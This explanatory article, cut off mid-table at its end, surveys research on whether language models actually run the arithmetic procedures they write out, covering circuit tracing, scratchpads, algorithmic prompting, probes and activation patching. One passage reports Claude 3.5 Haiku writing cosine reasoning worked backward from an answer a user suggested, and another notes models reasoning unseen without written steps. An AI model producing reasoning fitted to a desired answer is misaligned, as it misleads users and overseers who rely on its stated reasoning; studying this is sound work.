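# Scratchpad execution in language models: when the written procedure is the one the model runs

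## What does it mean to run a stated procedure?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models to answer questions, write code and do arithmetic. Scratchpad execution is a way of getting a model to carry out a known procedure, such as long addition, by having it write out each step before answering. Researchers proposed the method in 2021 to make models more accurate on calculations with many steps.

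The method also bears on the problem that a model can describe a procedure correctly and still reach its answer some other way. The *stated procedure* is the algorithm as a person or the model describes it, in words or in worked examples. The *explain–execute gap* is the difference between the procedure a model describes and the computation that produces its answer. If the model has to write the steps to get the answer, the description and the work should be the same text, and the gap should close. Whether it does depends on what "running" a procedure means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

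### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a digit. Models differ in how they split numbers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. Llama therefore has to generate both digits of 95 in one step, whereas a model that writes digit by digit generates each in a separate step.

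A language model runs its input through a stack of layers before it writes each token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main components, attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process the information at each position. The numbers that pass between layers are the model's *activations*. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*, and it produces the next token. That token is added to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as its input, so the model can draw on everything it has written so far.

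A *direct answer* is one that the model gives without first writing intermediate steps. The model then has to do all the calculation in the passes that produce the answer's tokens, and its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps those passes can perform. A *chain of thought* is free-form reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, with no prescribed procedure. A *scratchpad* is text in which the model writes intermediate results before its answer, and which it can read back.

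One recent design only loosely fits the idea of a fixed stack of layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model as a "looped" network, in which a block of layers runs repeatedly on its own output before the model writes anything. The loop adds hidden computation before the next token, much as extra layers would. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that looping does not by itself suppress visible reasoning.

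Language models can now do a good deal of unwritten work before giving a direct answer. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, told GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reply with one word and no reasoning, and checked that neither had used any reasoning tokens. One question asked for a chemical element, which a model could find by recalling which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname and matching the count to an atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30% of them. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%, over 50 attempts each. The test was informal, Subramani made up the questions, and the percentages are rough. Still, a model that can combine several facts without writing anything down might also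 write out steps that it did not need.

### One sum, two accounts

In March 2025, Anthropic published a small example that shows both sides of the explain–execute gap. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, the model replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). This reply correctly describes the schoolbook method.

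To see what had happened in the pass that wrote 95, the team used circuit tracing, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The researchers considered single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron may serve several unrelated functions. So they trained a substitute for Haiku's MLP layers, made of 30 million *features*. Only a few hundred of these are active on any one token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For addition, the researchers could check the names thoroughly by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

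For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a map of the active features with arrows showing how strongly each one contributes to later features and to the output token. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features while reducing the behavior explained by about a fifth. Because the graph describes the substitute, they finally suppressed particular features in Haiku itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

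For 36+59, one pathway in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another pathway determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup-table feature" for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a path of intermediate precision between the two. No step in this account carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

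The suppression experiments mostly support this. With the features for the final 6 of 36 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit that 9+9 would give. With the features for the final 9 of 59 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6+6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The graph came from a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=", but Lindsey and colleagues found the same set of features when they traced the 95 in the chat exchange. They also found the 6-and-9 lookup feature active in text with no plus sign, for instance where Haiku predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number and the year the journal began. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

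The tracing takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. The substitute also fails to reproduce part of Haiku's activity (the reconstruction error was 21.7% in the largest version), and the graph includes that remainder as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graph leaves out features that matter because something else has suppressed them. Even a substitute that matched Haiku's activity exactly might use a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

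These gaps weaken some claims about the addition case more than others. Experiments on Haiku itself support the two pathways, so there is good reason to believe in them. The claim that Haiku does no carrying anywhere is weaker, because some carrying could happen in the part of the computation that the graph misses. Haiku's description is also partly right, since it does add 6 and 9 using a memorized table, as most people do. Other work divides addition up differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B as parallel computations that determine the answer only in combination.

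Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text. It learns to add through many small automatic adjustments to its internal connections, which favor whatever produces the right token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same research, suggests that the model learns the first skill from explanations written by people but has to develop its own strategies for the second. Nothing in this process forces the model's explanation to match its method. The explanation also cannot have contributed to the answer, because Haiku wrote 95 before it wrote anything about carrying.

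### Putting the work into text

A scratchpad reverses that order. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the steps of long addition between the question and the answer. They had noticed a relative of the explain–execute gap in the models of the time, which could write a program that solved a task and yet fail to predict what the program would output. One of their worked examples is 29+57, with spaces between the digits so that each digit is a token of its own. Its content, laid out as a table, is this:

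| Point in the procedure | Digits left to add | Sum so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 9 and 5 7 | (empty) | 0 |
| After one step | 2 and 5 | 6 | 1 |
| After two steps | none | 8 6 | 0 |

Each row is a *state*, which holds the values that the procedure must carry from one step to the next. The *step rule* turns one state into the next and is the same at every step. Here it adds the last remaining digit of each number and the carry, puts the final digit of the result in front of the sum so far, and sets the new carry to 1 if the result was 10 or more. The *trace* is the whole sequence of steps and intermediate values that the model writes in one run. Developers can teach the format by training a model on many such traces. They can also use *algorithmic prompting*, which means putting fully worked, unambiguous runs of the algorithm in the prompt, with no further training.

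Nye and colleagues gave several reasons why writing out intermediate steps should help. Longer problems get longer traces, and so more forward passes. The model can store intermediate values in the text and look them up through attention, instead of keeping them all in its activations as it must when answering directly. It also has to write each value as something definite, such as a 0 or 1 for a carry, which stops a small error in an activation from growing over later steps. People can also read the trace and find where it went wrong.

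The storage of intermediate results in the scratchpad matters most for the explain–execute gap. After the first step of 29+57, the scratchpad contains the carried 1, and the forward pass that writes the next digit can read it there. If that pass does read the 1 and adds it to 2 and 5, the text is part of the calculation.

But nothing compels the model to use what it has written. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, observes that scratchpads preserve intermediate states but don't constrain or check the steps between them. The question also stays in the context, so on any pass the model can go back to 29+57 and ignore the lines in between.

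In free-form reasoning, a model can write steps that it worked out backward from a suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot compute this cosine directly. The attribution graph indicates that it divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach that answer. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, the graph contained the real calculation, and a misleading suggestion did not change the final answer. The written reasoning looks similar in the two cases, and in both it came before the answer.

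### Four claims

"The model runs the procedure it states" can therefore mean any of the following:

1. The written steps are correct.
2. The answer depends on them.
3. Each written state is computed from the previous one by the stated step rule.
4. The computation inside a single step also follows the description.

Either claim can hold without the other, as the sum 29+57 shows. Suppose a model writes the trace in the table without error but computes its answer directly from the question, by something like Haiku's two pathways. Claim (1) then holds but claim (2) fails, because the model would still answer 86 if someone changed the last line of the trace to 7 6. If a model instead writes 9+7=15, ends its trace with 8 5 and uses that trace to answer 85, claim (2) holds but claim (1) fails.

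Now suppose the model works out 86 silently at the start, fills in lines that fit, and copies its answer from the last one. The steps are correct and the answer depends on them, at least on the final line, but claim (3) fails. Changing the carry in the middle row from 1 to 0 would expose this. The step rule would then give 7 6 on the next line, because 2+5+0 is 7, but this model would still write 8 6. Claim (3) can also hold when claim (1) fails. If a model miscopies 57 as 51 in its first line but applies the rule correctly at every later step, it gets 0 carry 1, then 8, and answers 80 instead of 86.

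Claim (4) concerns what happens between one written state and the next. In the second step, the rule says to add 2 and 5 and then the carry. A model might read all three digits from the line above and produce 8 from a single memorized association, without computing 7 first. Claim (3) would hold, because the new state depends on the old one as the rule requires, but claim (4) would fail. Conversely, a model might add 2 and 5 and then 1, but get the 1 by adding 9 and 7 again from the question. Claim (4) would then hold, but claim (3) would fail because the model didn't use the written carry.

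How much claim (4) requires depends on how small the procedure's steps are. "Add 9 and 7" doesn't specify how to add them, so a lookup table satisfies it as well as any other method. If the same scratchpad handled two digits at a time, a single step could contain a sum like 36+59, and Haiku's size estimate would then depart from a description that mentions carrying.

An ordinary program can check claim (1) by producing the correct trace and comparing it with the model's. To test claims (2) and (3), researchers change a written value, let the model continue, and see what follows from the change. For claim (4), they have to look inside the network. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a value, such as the carry, from the model's activations. It can show that the value is present there, but not that the model uses it. *Activation patching* tests for use by replacing some activations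 with those from another input and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Length generalization*, which means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training or in the prompt's examples, provides indirect evidence. A model that applies one rule repeatedly should manage twelve digits after learning on eight, provided it can keep its place in the longer text.

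## How are models taught written procedures?

Nye and colleagues taught procedures by training models on thousands of finished traces. A year later, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, put a few very detailed traces in the prompt without changing the model. Both groups used models far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Their trace formats still matter because later work builds on them and they show how much of a procedure someone has to write down before a model can follow it.

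### Training on scratchpads

Each of Nye and colleagues' training examples has an input, which is the problem, and a target, which is everything the model should write in reply. For 29+57, the target puts four lines between a tag that opens the scratchpad and a tag that closes it, and then gives the answer. The first three lines hold the states already described for this sum:

| Line of the target | What it records |
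|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The starting state. The sum will follow the comma, and "C" is the carry. |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | The state after adding 9 and 7, which disappear from the line. |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | The state after adding 2, 5 and the carried 1. |
| 0 8 6 | The final carry, 0, goes in front of the sum. |
| 8 6 (after the closing tag) | The answer, without the leading zero. |

The right-hand column is for human readers. The model receives only the lines on the left, which don't state the rule for carrying, so it has to infer that rule from many examples.

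The researchers trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. They trained a second set to answer the same sums directly, without the scratchpad lines. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models could add numbers of up to eight digits, while the direct-answer models failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the direct-answer models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved with size.

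The second task, evaluating polynomials, used coarser steps. To evaluate −7x²+7x+5 at x=1, the scratchpad lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. With four worked examples in its prompt and no further training, a 137-billion-parameter model got 8.8% of the problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad. After training on 10,000 polynomials, an 8-billion-parameter model got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% with the scratchpad. The scratchpad omits the powers and products inside each term, which may be one reason about half of the answers were still wrong.

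In both of these tasks, a person had designed the trace for one algorithm. For the third task, Nye and colleagues gave the model a short Python program and had it write a trace that alternates between the line of code being run and the values of all the variables after that line. One program uses a counter to double 6 twice. Its trace shows the counter falling from 2 to 1 to 0 while the other value goes from 6 to 12 to 24. The procedure can now differ on every problem because the model gets it as part of the question.

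On simple computer-generated programs, tracing raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5% after training. On programs written by people, tracing needed much more training data before it helped. With only 374 programming tasks to train on, the tracing model solved 5.1% of the test tasks, against 10.3% for direct answers. The researchers then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them on a computer and added the real traces to the training data. Tracing rose to 17.3%, while direct answering fell to 5.1%. With further traces from other sources, the tracing model reached 26.6%, though some of its correct outputs followed incorrect traces.

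### Training on the steps or writing them?

The scratchpad models had room to write, and their training examples also included every carry and partial sum, which the direct-answer examples left out. This information might have taught the models a better internal method of addition, in which case they could have skipped writing the steps at test time.

Nye and colleagues checked this for long addition. They took models already trained with the scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly, using the same procedure as for the original direct-answer models. The retrained models did not do significantly better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from writing the steps while solving the problem.

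The researchers concluded that the extra information in training does not seem to be solely responsible. The second round of training could also have erased some of what the first taught. Even if models need to write, the experiment does not show whether they read the written carry or just benefit from the additional forward passes.

### Prompts that leave less to guess

A model that sees three traces in a prompt has much less evidence about when to carry than a model that trains on 100,000. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 182+376. The ones column (2+6) produces no carry, the tens column (8+7) produces a carry of 1, and the hundreds column (1+3 plus the carried 1) adds up to 5, so it produces no carry. The correct rule is to carry when the column's total is at least 10. But carrying whenever one digit is odd and the other even would fit this sum equally well, and so would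 carrying only from the tens column.

Algorithmic prompting removes this ambiguity by writing out the calculation behind each value. The prompt contains three worked sums, and the first is 128+367. After listing the digits of each number and counting them, it goes through these steps:

| Digits still to add | Total of the last digits and the carry | Digit for the answer | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|
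| 1, 2, 8 and 3, 6, 7 | 8+7+0 = 15 | 5, the remainder when 15 is divided by 10 | (15−5)/10 = 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 2+6+1 = 9 | 9 | (9−9)/10 = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1+3+0 = 4 | 4 | (4−4)/10 = 0 |

The carry now visibly comes from the total, so a rule about odd and even digits no longer fits the text. The other two sums, 9980+29 and 802+7145, cover numbers of unequal length, a total of exactly 10, and a last carry that makes the answer one digit longer.

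Choosing better sums would not have been enough. The ones column of 9980+29 already rules out the odd-and-even rule, because it adds an even digit, 0, to an odd digit, 9, without producing a carry. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the model with the same three sums in the bare scratchpad format, it did extremely badly. Accuracy rose substantially when they added the arithmetic for each digit and carry. They suspect that the bare format was strict enough to pull the model away from sums it had memorized, but not clear enough to convey the correct rule.

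The first column of the table deals with a different problem, which is that a model told to take the third digit from the right at one step and the fourth at the next has to locate a new position every time. The prompt avoids this by copying out the digits that remain after each step, so the model always takes the last one. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the copied lists, and also when they removed the formula for the carry. Copying makes the traces long, and because the model could handle only 8,000 tokens at once, the test was limited to sums with answers of up to 19 digits.

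That model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Zhou and colleagues compared their prompts with the best alternative they had for each task, at or near the greatest length they could test:

| Task | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits in the answer | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 digits in the answer | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 digits in the answer | 79.7% | 5.5% |
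| Parity (whether a list of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s) | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The baseline was a prompt of plain questions and answers for addition and subtraction, a chain of thought for multiplication, and the accuracy of guessing for parity. The worked sums in the addition prompt had answers of at most five digits, so the model followed the procedure for many more steps than it had seen in the prompt.

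The algorithmic prompts are also much longer than the plain ones, and length alone might have helped. The researchers tested this on a mixture of additions and subtractions by adding examples to the plain prompt until it had as many tokens as the algorithmic one, but accuracy did not improve.

The model also relied on what the words in the prompt mean. Accuracy dropped slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed most of the English and left symbols and keywords such as "Len" for length. It dropped further when they replaced the keywords with nonsense, and a great deal when they used keywords that normally mean something else, such as "Min" where the procedure needs a maximum. So the model interpreted the worked examples partly through what it had learned in its original training. But it also used the worked steps themselves, since systematic errors in them brought its accuracy close to zero.

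The multiplication prompt has the model multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits directly, without writing out the steps, because Codex could usually do that unaided. This saves many lines, but the prompt doesn't specify how the model computes those products.

### Combining procedures

A useful procedure often contains others, so Zhou and colleagues tested prompts that demonstrated more than one procedure. They first combined two examples of addition with four of subtraction. The model chose the right procedure for each question and added almost as well as before. Removing the addition examples made its subtraction worse, which they present as a sign that learning one skill helped with the other. But six examples of subtraction alone worked as well as the mixed set, so each addition example helped about as much as one more subtraction example would have.

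They then built larger procedures out of smaller ones. One prompt had two examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three, and one that turned a multiplication into repeated addition. The model did much better with this prompt than with the multiplication example alone.

Many of these traces exceeded the model's 8,000-token limit. One solution was to discard everything except the last completed step and have the model continue from there. This let the model finish a considerable share of the unfinished problems. It worked because each step writes out the full state, so later steps don't depend on the earlier lines.

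Word problems caused more trouble. The researchers took 108 addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions. They wrote out the addition procedure inside some of the worked solutions in the prompt and used a flag to switch it on or off. The model became much worse at working out what to add with the flag on, but did about as well as with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with the flag off. Having the model outline its solution first recovered only part of the lost performance. The researchers call this interference and suggest that loose reasoning in words and strict rule-following work poorly together in one text.

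Splitting the work between two copies of the model raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8% on 50 problems with larger numbers. One copy read the problem and sent each sum to the other, which had only the addition prompt. Accuracy on the additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%. But the share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special markers for sending a sum still disturbed the first copy's reasoning.

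### Newer training on arithmetic traces

Recent experiments with small models suggest that the choice of steps matters. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks with about 10 million parameters, excluding their vocabulary tables. The first division format required the model to guess a large multiple of the divisor at each step. After 100,000 training steps, the model solved 4% of the divisions in a small test. Kasliwal then switched to schoolbook long division, which finds one digit of the answer at a time, and also changed the order of the training material. The model reached 56% on the same test after 30,000 training steps.

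On a larger test, this model solved 86.7% of divisions by a one-digit number but only 9.4% of divisions by a two-digit number. Each digit of the answer is harder to find when the divisor has two digits, and the trace doesn't show how to find it.

Multiplication failed for a similar reason. For 983×43, the model wrote all six partial products correctly, from 900×40=36000 to 3×3=9. The format then required it to add all six at once, and it wrote 43992 instead of 42269. Kasliwal proposes adding them in pairs, which the model could probably manage, but has not tested this. Further training can evidently wipe out a procedure that a small model has learned. In Kasliwal's experiments, accuracy on single-digit division fell from 86.7% to zero when training returned to addition and subtraction. This is a reason for caution about Nye and colleagues' retraining test.

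Some developers train a model on the parts of a procedure before the whole procedure. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 trains first on separate additions and multiplications, then on traces that combine four such sub-tasks into a complete multiplication. The training data includes relatively few complete traces because their length makes training slow.

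A trace can also follow the order in which the model writes. In Nye and colleagues' format, the sum grows from right to left, although a model produces text from left to right. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, used GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic that starts with the largest digits. For 29+57, the method adds 2 and 5 to get 7, then adds 9 and 7 to get 16, raises the earlier 7 to 8, and puts the 6 after it. The researchers trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on 90,000 such traces, written out in Indonesian, covering all four operations on numbers of up to three digits. It solved more than 80% of problems outside its training data. The model learned the order of the steps early, while it was still getting many of the single-digit calculations wrong, and its answers became accurate only as those calculations improved.

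Most current chatbots learn to write out their work through less prescriptive training. Nye and colleagues had suggested rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it discover how to use the scratchpad. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common stage of training, does much the same. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model published at each stage of its training. On sums of two, four and six digits, only the final version, after reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate when it reasoned in writing than when it gave just the answer. Its gain of 6.2 percentage points was not significantly larger than the earliest version's change in accuracy.

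In a second test, which had a clearer result, Dalton gave each version reasoning written by another version and had it produce its own final answer. All three did better with the final version's reasoning, and they did about equally well when given the same reasoning. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them. However, the test included only finished reasoning, and the final version often failed to finish on six-digit sums.

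### Moving the state out of the text

A longer trace gives the model more text in which to lose its place. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that scratchpads and other format changes let models handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. Several newer systems handle much longer inputs by keeping the state outside the running text.

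In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models learned long addition and multiplication from traces of repeated calls to an external tool. They stayed accurate on numbers with orders of magnitude more digits than any in training. Without the tool, or with only one call to it, they could go little or no further than their training lengths. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), small trained controllers, which are not language models, write one symbol at a time and move to the next position. Some learned from additions of at most three digits and then correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, although success varied with the details of training.

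*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applied this idea to a language model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that can read images, is shown three cells of a worksheet at a time, for instance two digits and a carry. In one forward pass, it outputs the resulting digit, the new carry and the next operation. Ordinary software writes these down and moves to the next three cells. Because the model is shown nothing else, only 2,446 views are possible. Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and checked its output on each. If the output is right for every view and the software is correct, a calculation of any length must be right.

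Before this training, the model got 12 of the 2,446 views right. With eight solved views in the prompt, it got 158 right of the 2,380 that Mohsenvand tested. A few examples were therefore no substitute for training this small model, even when each step was as simple as adding two digits and a carry.

### Current models without tools

Today's largest models no longer need a prescribed trace for sums and products of the lengths that Zhou and colleagues tested, as long as they have enough tokens to write out their work. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. In an informal check,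 *LLM Mental Math* (2025), no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, but by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all their multiplications right, including the nine-digit ones.

Models do worse when researchers ask for the answer alone. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write just the answer to sums of 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, without written reasoning, most models could solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems, but even the leading models it covered could not solve five-digit ones.

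Writing out reasoning doesn't help every model, however. In Mohsenvand's comparison, the untrained Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned first. After training on single steps, and with software to keep track of its place, the same model solved all 220.

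## Does the answer come from the written steps?

Current models can often add long numbers without a prescribed trace, so a correct trace followed by a correct answer doesn't establish claim (2), that the answer came from the trace. Claim (3) is the stronger claim that the model computes each written state from the previous one using the step rule. Researchers have tested these claims by putting errors in the prompt, reading and replacing a model's activations, and swapping the written text itself.

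### Errors in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues checked in two ways whether Codex followed the addition procedure in their prompt. First, they looked at the traces it wrote and found that whenever the final answer was correct, every intermediate step was too. If Codex had added in some other way, without using the written steps, it should occasionally have made a mistake in a step and still given the right answer.

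This fits claim (2), but the same pattern would appear if Codex had computed the whole sum internally and then written steps to match.

In the second check, the researchers introduced errors into the worked examples in the prompt. Each step contains an equation such as 8+7+0=15, and they changed only the second digit, so that it might read 8+3+0=15. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained such an error, and fell to nearly zero when all of them did.

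So Codex did not just take the layout from the prompt and fill it in with addition it already knew. It might have, since earlier work with plain question-and-answer prompts had found that wrong answers in the examples did little harm. The small effect of occasional errors also makes sense, since most steps still showed the right rule.

But the errors were in the examples, and Codex wrote its own trace for each new sum. The test shows that Codex relied on the worked steps in the prompt. It doesn't show whether Codex read the carry of 1 it had written when it worked out the next step. We also can't tell from accuracy near zero whether Codex carried out the faulty steps or failed to follow any consistent procedure, because an equation like 8+3+0=15 gives no rule that could be applied to a new sum.

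### Patching the chain

For evidence about the model's own steps, researchers have looked at its activations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied multi-step arithmetic, and their revised version of 2026 covers nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The problems are short lists of equations with single-digit values, such as A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?. After three worked examples, the model writes this chain:

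A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6

In the chain, the model copies the equations from the question, works out B (the sub-answer) and uses it to find A. Eight of the nine models got at least 99.9% of these two-step problems right, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, got 93%.

To find out when a model arrives at the 5 and the 6, the researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each token position and layer. They trained them on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others, and no sum such as 2+3 appeared in both sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes at token positions in the question predicted the sub-answer with 50.5% accuracy and the final answer with 17.9%. Within the chain, accuracy rose to about 97–100% for both.

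The figure for the final answer is about as low as possible. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. The result for the sub-answer is less clear, because the probes' accuracy before the chain ranged from 29% in Mistral-Nemo to 67% in Qwen2.5-32B. Some models may therefore start computing 2+3 while they read the question.

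In problems with three calculations, probes could read the values one after another, each in the equation where the model wrote it. When the question included an equation that the answer didn't need, no probe read that equation's value in Qwen2.5-7B with more than 44% accuracy. This suggests that the model works out what the chain requires as it writes the chain.

To test whether the model uses these values, Kudo and colleagues used activation patching. For example, one problem has the answer 6 (A=2+B, B=1+3) and another has the answer 7 (A=1+B, B=2+4). The researchers ran the model on the second problem and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the first problem, left the text of the chain unchanged, and replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with the recorded ones. If the model wrote 7 instead of 6, the replaced activations must have influenced the answer.

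Patching the chain often changed the answer, while patching the question barely did. The researchers also tested earlier points in the chain. Besides the equation that the model was in the middle of writing, these were the parts that mattered in Qwen2.5-7B, shown for the problem with A=1+B and B=2+3:

| What the model is about to write | Where patching changed it | Where patching had little or no effect |
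|---|---|---|
| The 5 in B=5 | B=2+3 in the chain | B=2+3 in the question |
| The 5 in A=1+5 | B=5 | B=2+3, in the chain or the question |
| The 6 in A=6 | A=1+5 | The question |

Each value depends on the latest place where the chain states what the model needs, as claim (3) predicts. In the middle row, if the model had got the 5 in A=1+5 by adding 2 and 3 again, patching B=2+3 should have changed the 5. Only patching B=5 had a strong effect, so the model was probably looking up the value it had already written.

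The experiment has limits, some of them deliberate. The researchers held the text of the chain fixed and let the model generate only the value under test. The results show that the answer depends on the chain, but not whether something the model settled before writing shaped the chain. The problems are synthetic and involve one small calculation at a time. Outside the Qwen family, the question also had a weak effect on the written sub-answer. When Llama-3.2-3B made mistakes, a probe had often read the correct value of B shortly before the model wrote a wrong one, so the written state doesn't always match what the model had represented.

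*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, cites the paper's 2024 version as evidence that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact. But the revised version concludes that, on these problems, models compute their answers while writing the chain.

### What probes miss

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (November 2026), independent researcher Shalev Merin questioned how much probes can show about whether a model holds a value. The paper began with the simplest such value, a digit copied from the question. The experiment used 77 word problems, with ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference in the model's activations between those copies at the end of the prompt had to come from that digit.

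A probe that compared each copy with the average of its set could identify the digit. Its accuracy averaged 79–88% in three of the four models and was above 90% in the fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached only 12–27%, where guessing would give 10%. Even after training on about 45,000 questions, the best standard probe reached 52%. Standard probes often missed a digit that was present, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent.

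A successful probe is ambiguous too. Every token that Shalev Merin varied, including a color word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace at the end of the prompt. A probe that reads 5 after B=2+3 may therefore be detecting traces of the 2 and the 3, even if the model never added them.

These problems affect Kudo and colleagues' two results differently. Their failure to decode the final answer before the chain is more informative than it would be with varied word problems, because their problems of each type share the same wording. Shalev Merin found that standard probes read copied digits with 96–100% accuracy on prompts that differ only in their numbers. Their partial success in decoding the sub-answer is more doubtful, but if that probe was only picking up the inputs, the model had computed even less before the chain than the 50.5% suggests.

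A value can also be readable at a token where the model doesn't use it. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country but never writes it. At the city's name, replacing the part of the activations that represents the country with another country's made the model give that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the prompt's last token, a simple classifier could read the country 92–100% of the time from the middle layers on, but replacing it there had no effect.

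Shalev Merin used such tests to re-examine the two-step problems in Qwen2.5-7B. The standard probe again read both answers before the chain, with somewhat higher accuracies of 64% for the sub-answer and 32% for the final answer. Merin then tested whether the sub-answer read by the probe changed correctly when a minus sign replaced the plus in the problem. The result was unclear, so the signal could have been a generic mixture of the two inputs.

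Replacing activations revealed more when the chain was shortened so that the model wrote B=5 without first copying out B=2+3. Replacing all the activations at the end of the question's equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that represents the copied digit had the same effect. Replacing the part that represents B, with the copied digit's contribution removed, changed it in only 2%. The model was evidently taking the digit from the question and doing the sum later, but the tests could not show whether it also held a finished sub-answer before it began the chain.

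They were more decisive when the model had to answer directly. The main experiment used pairs of problems like these:

| Problem | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=3+2 | 5 | 6 |
| A=2+B, B=2+2 | 4 | 6 |

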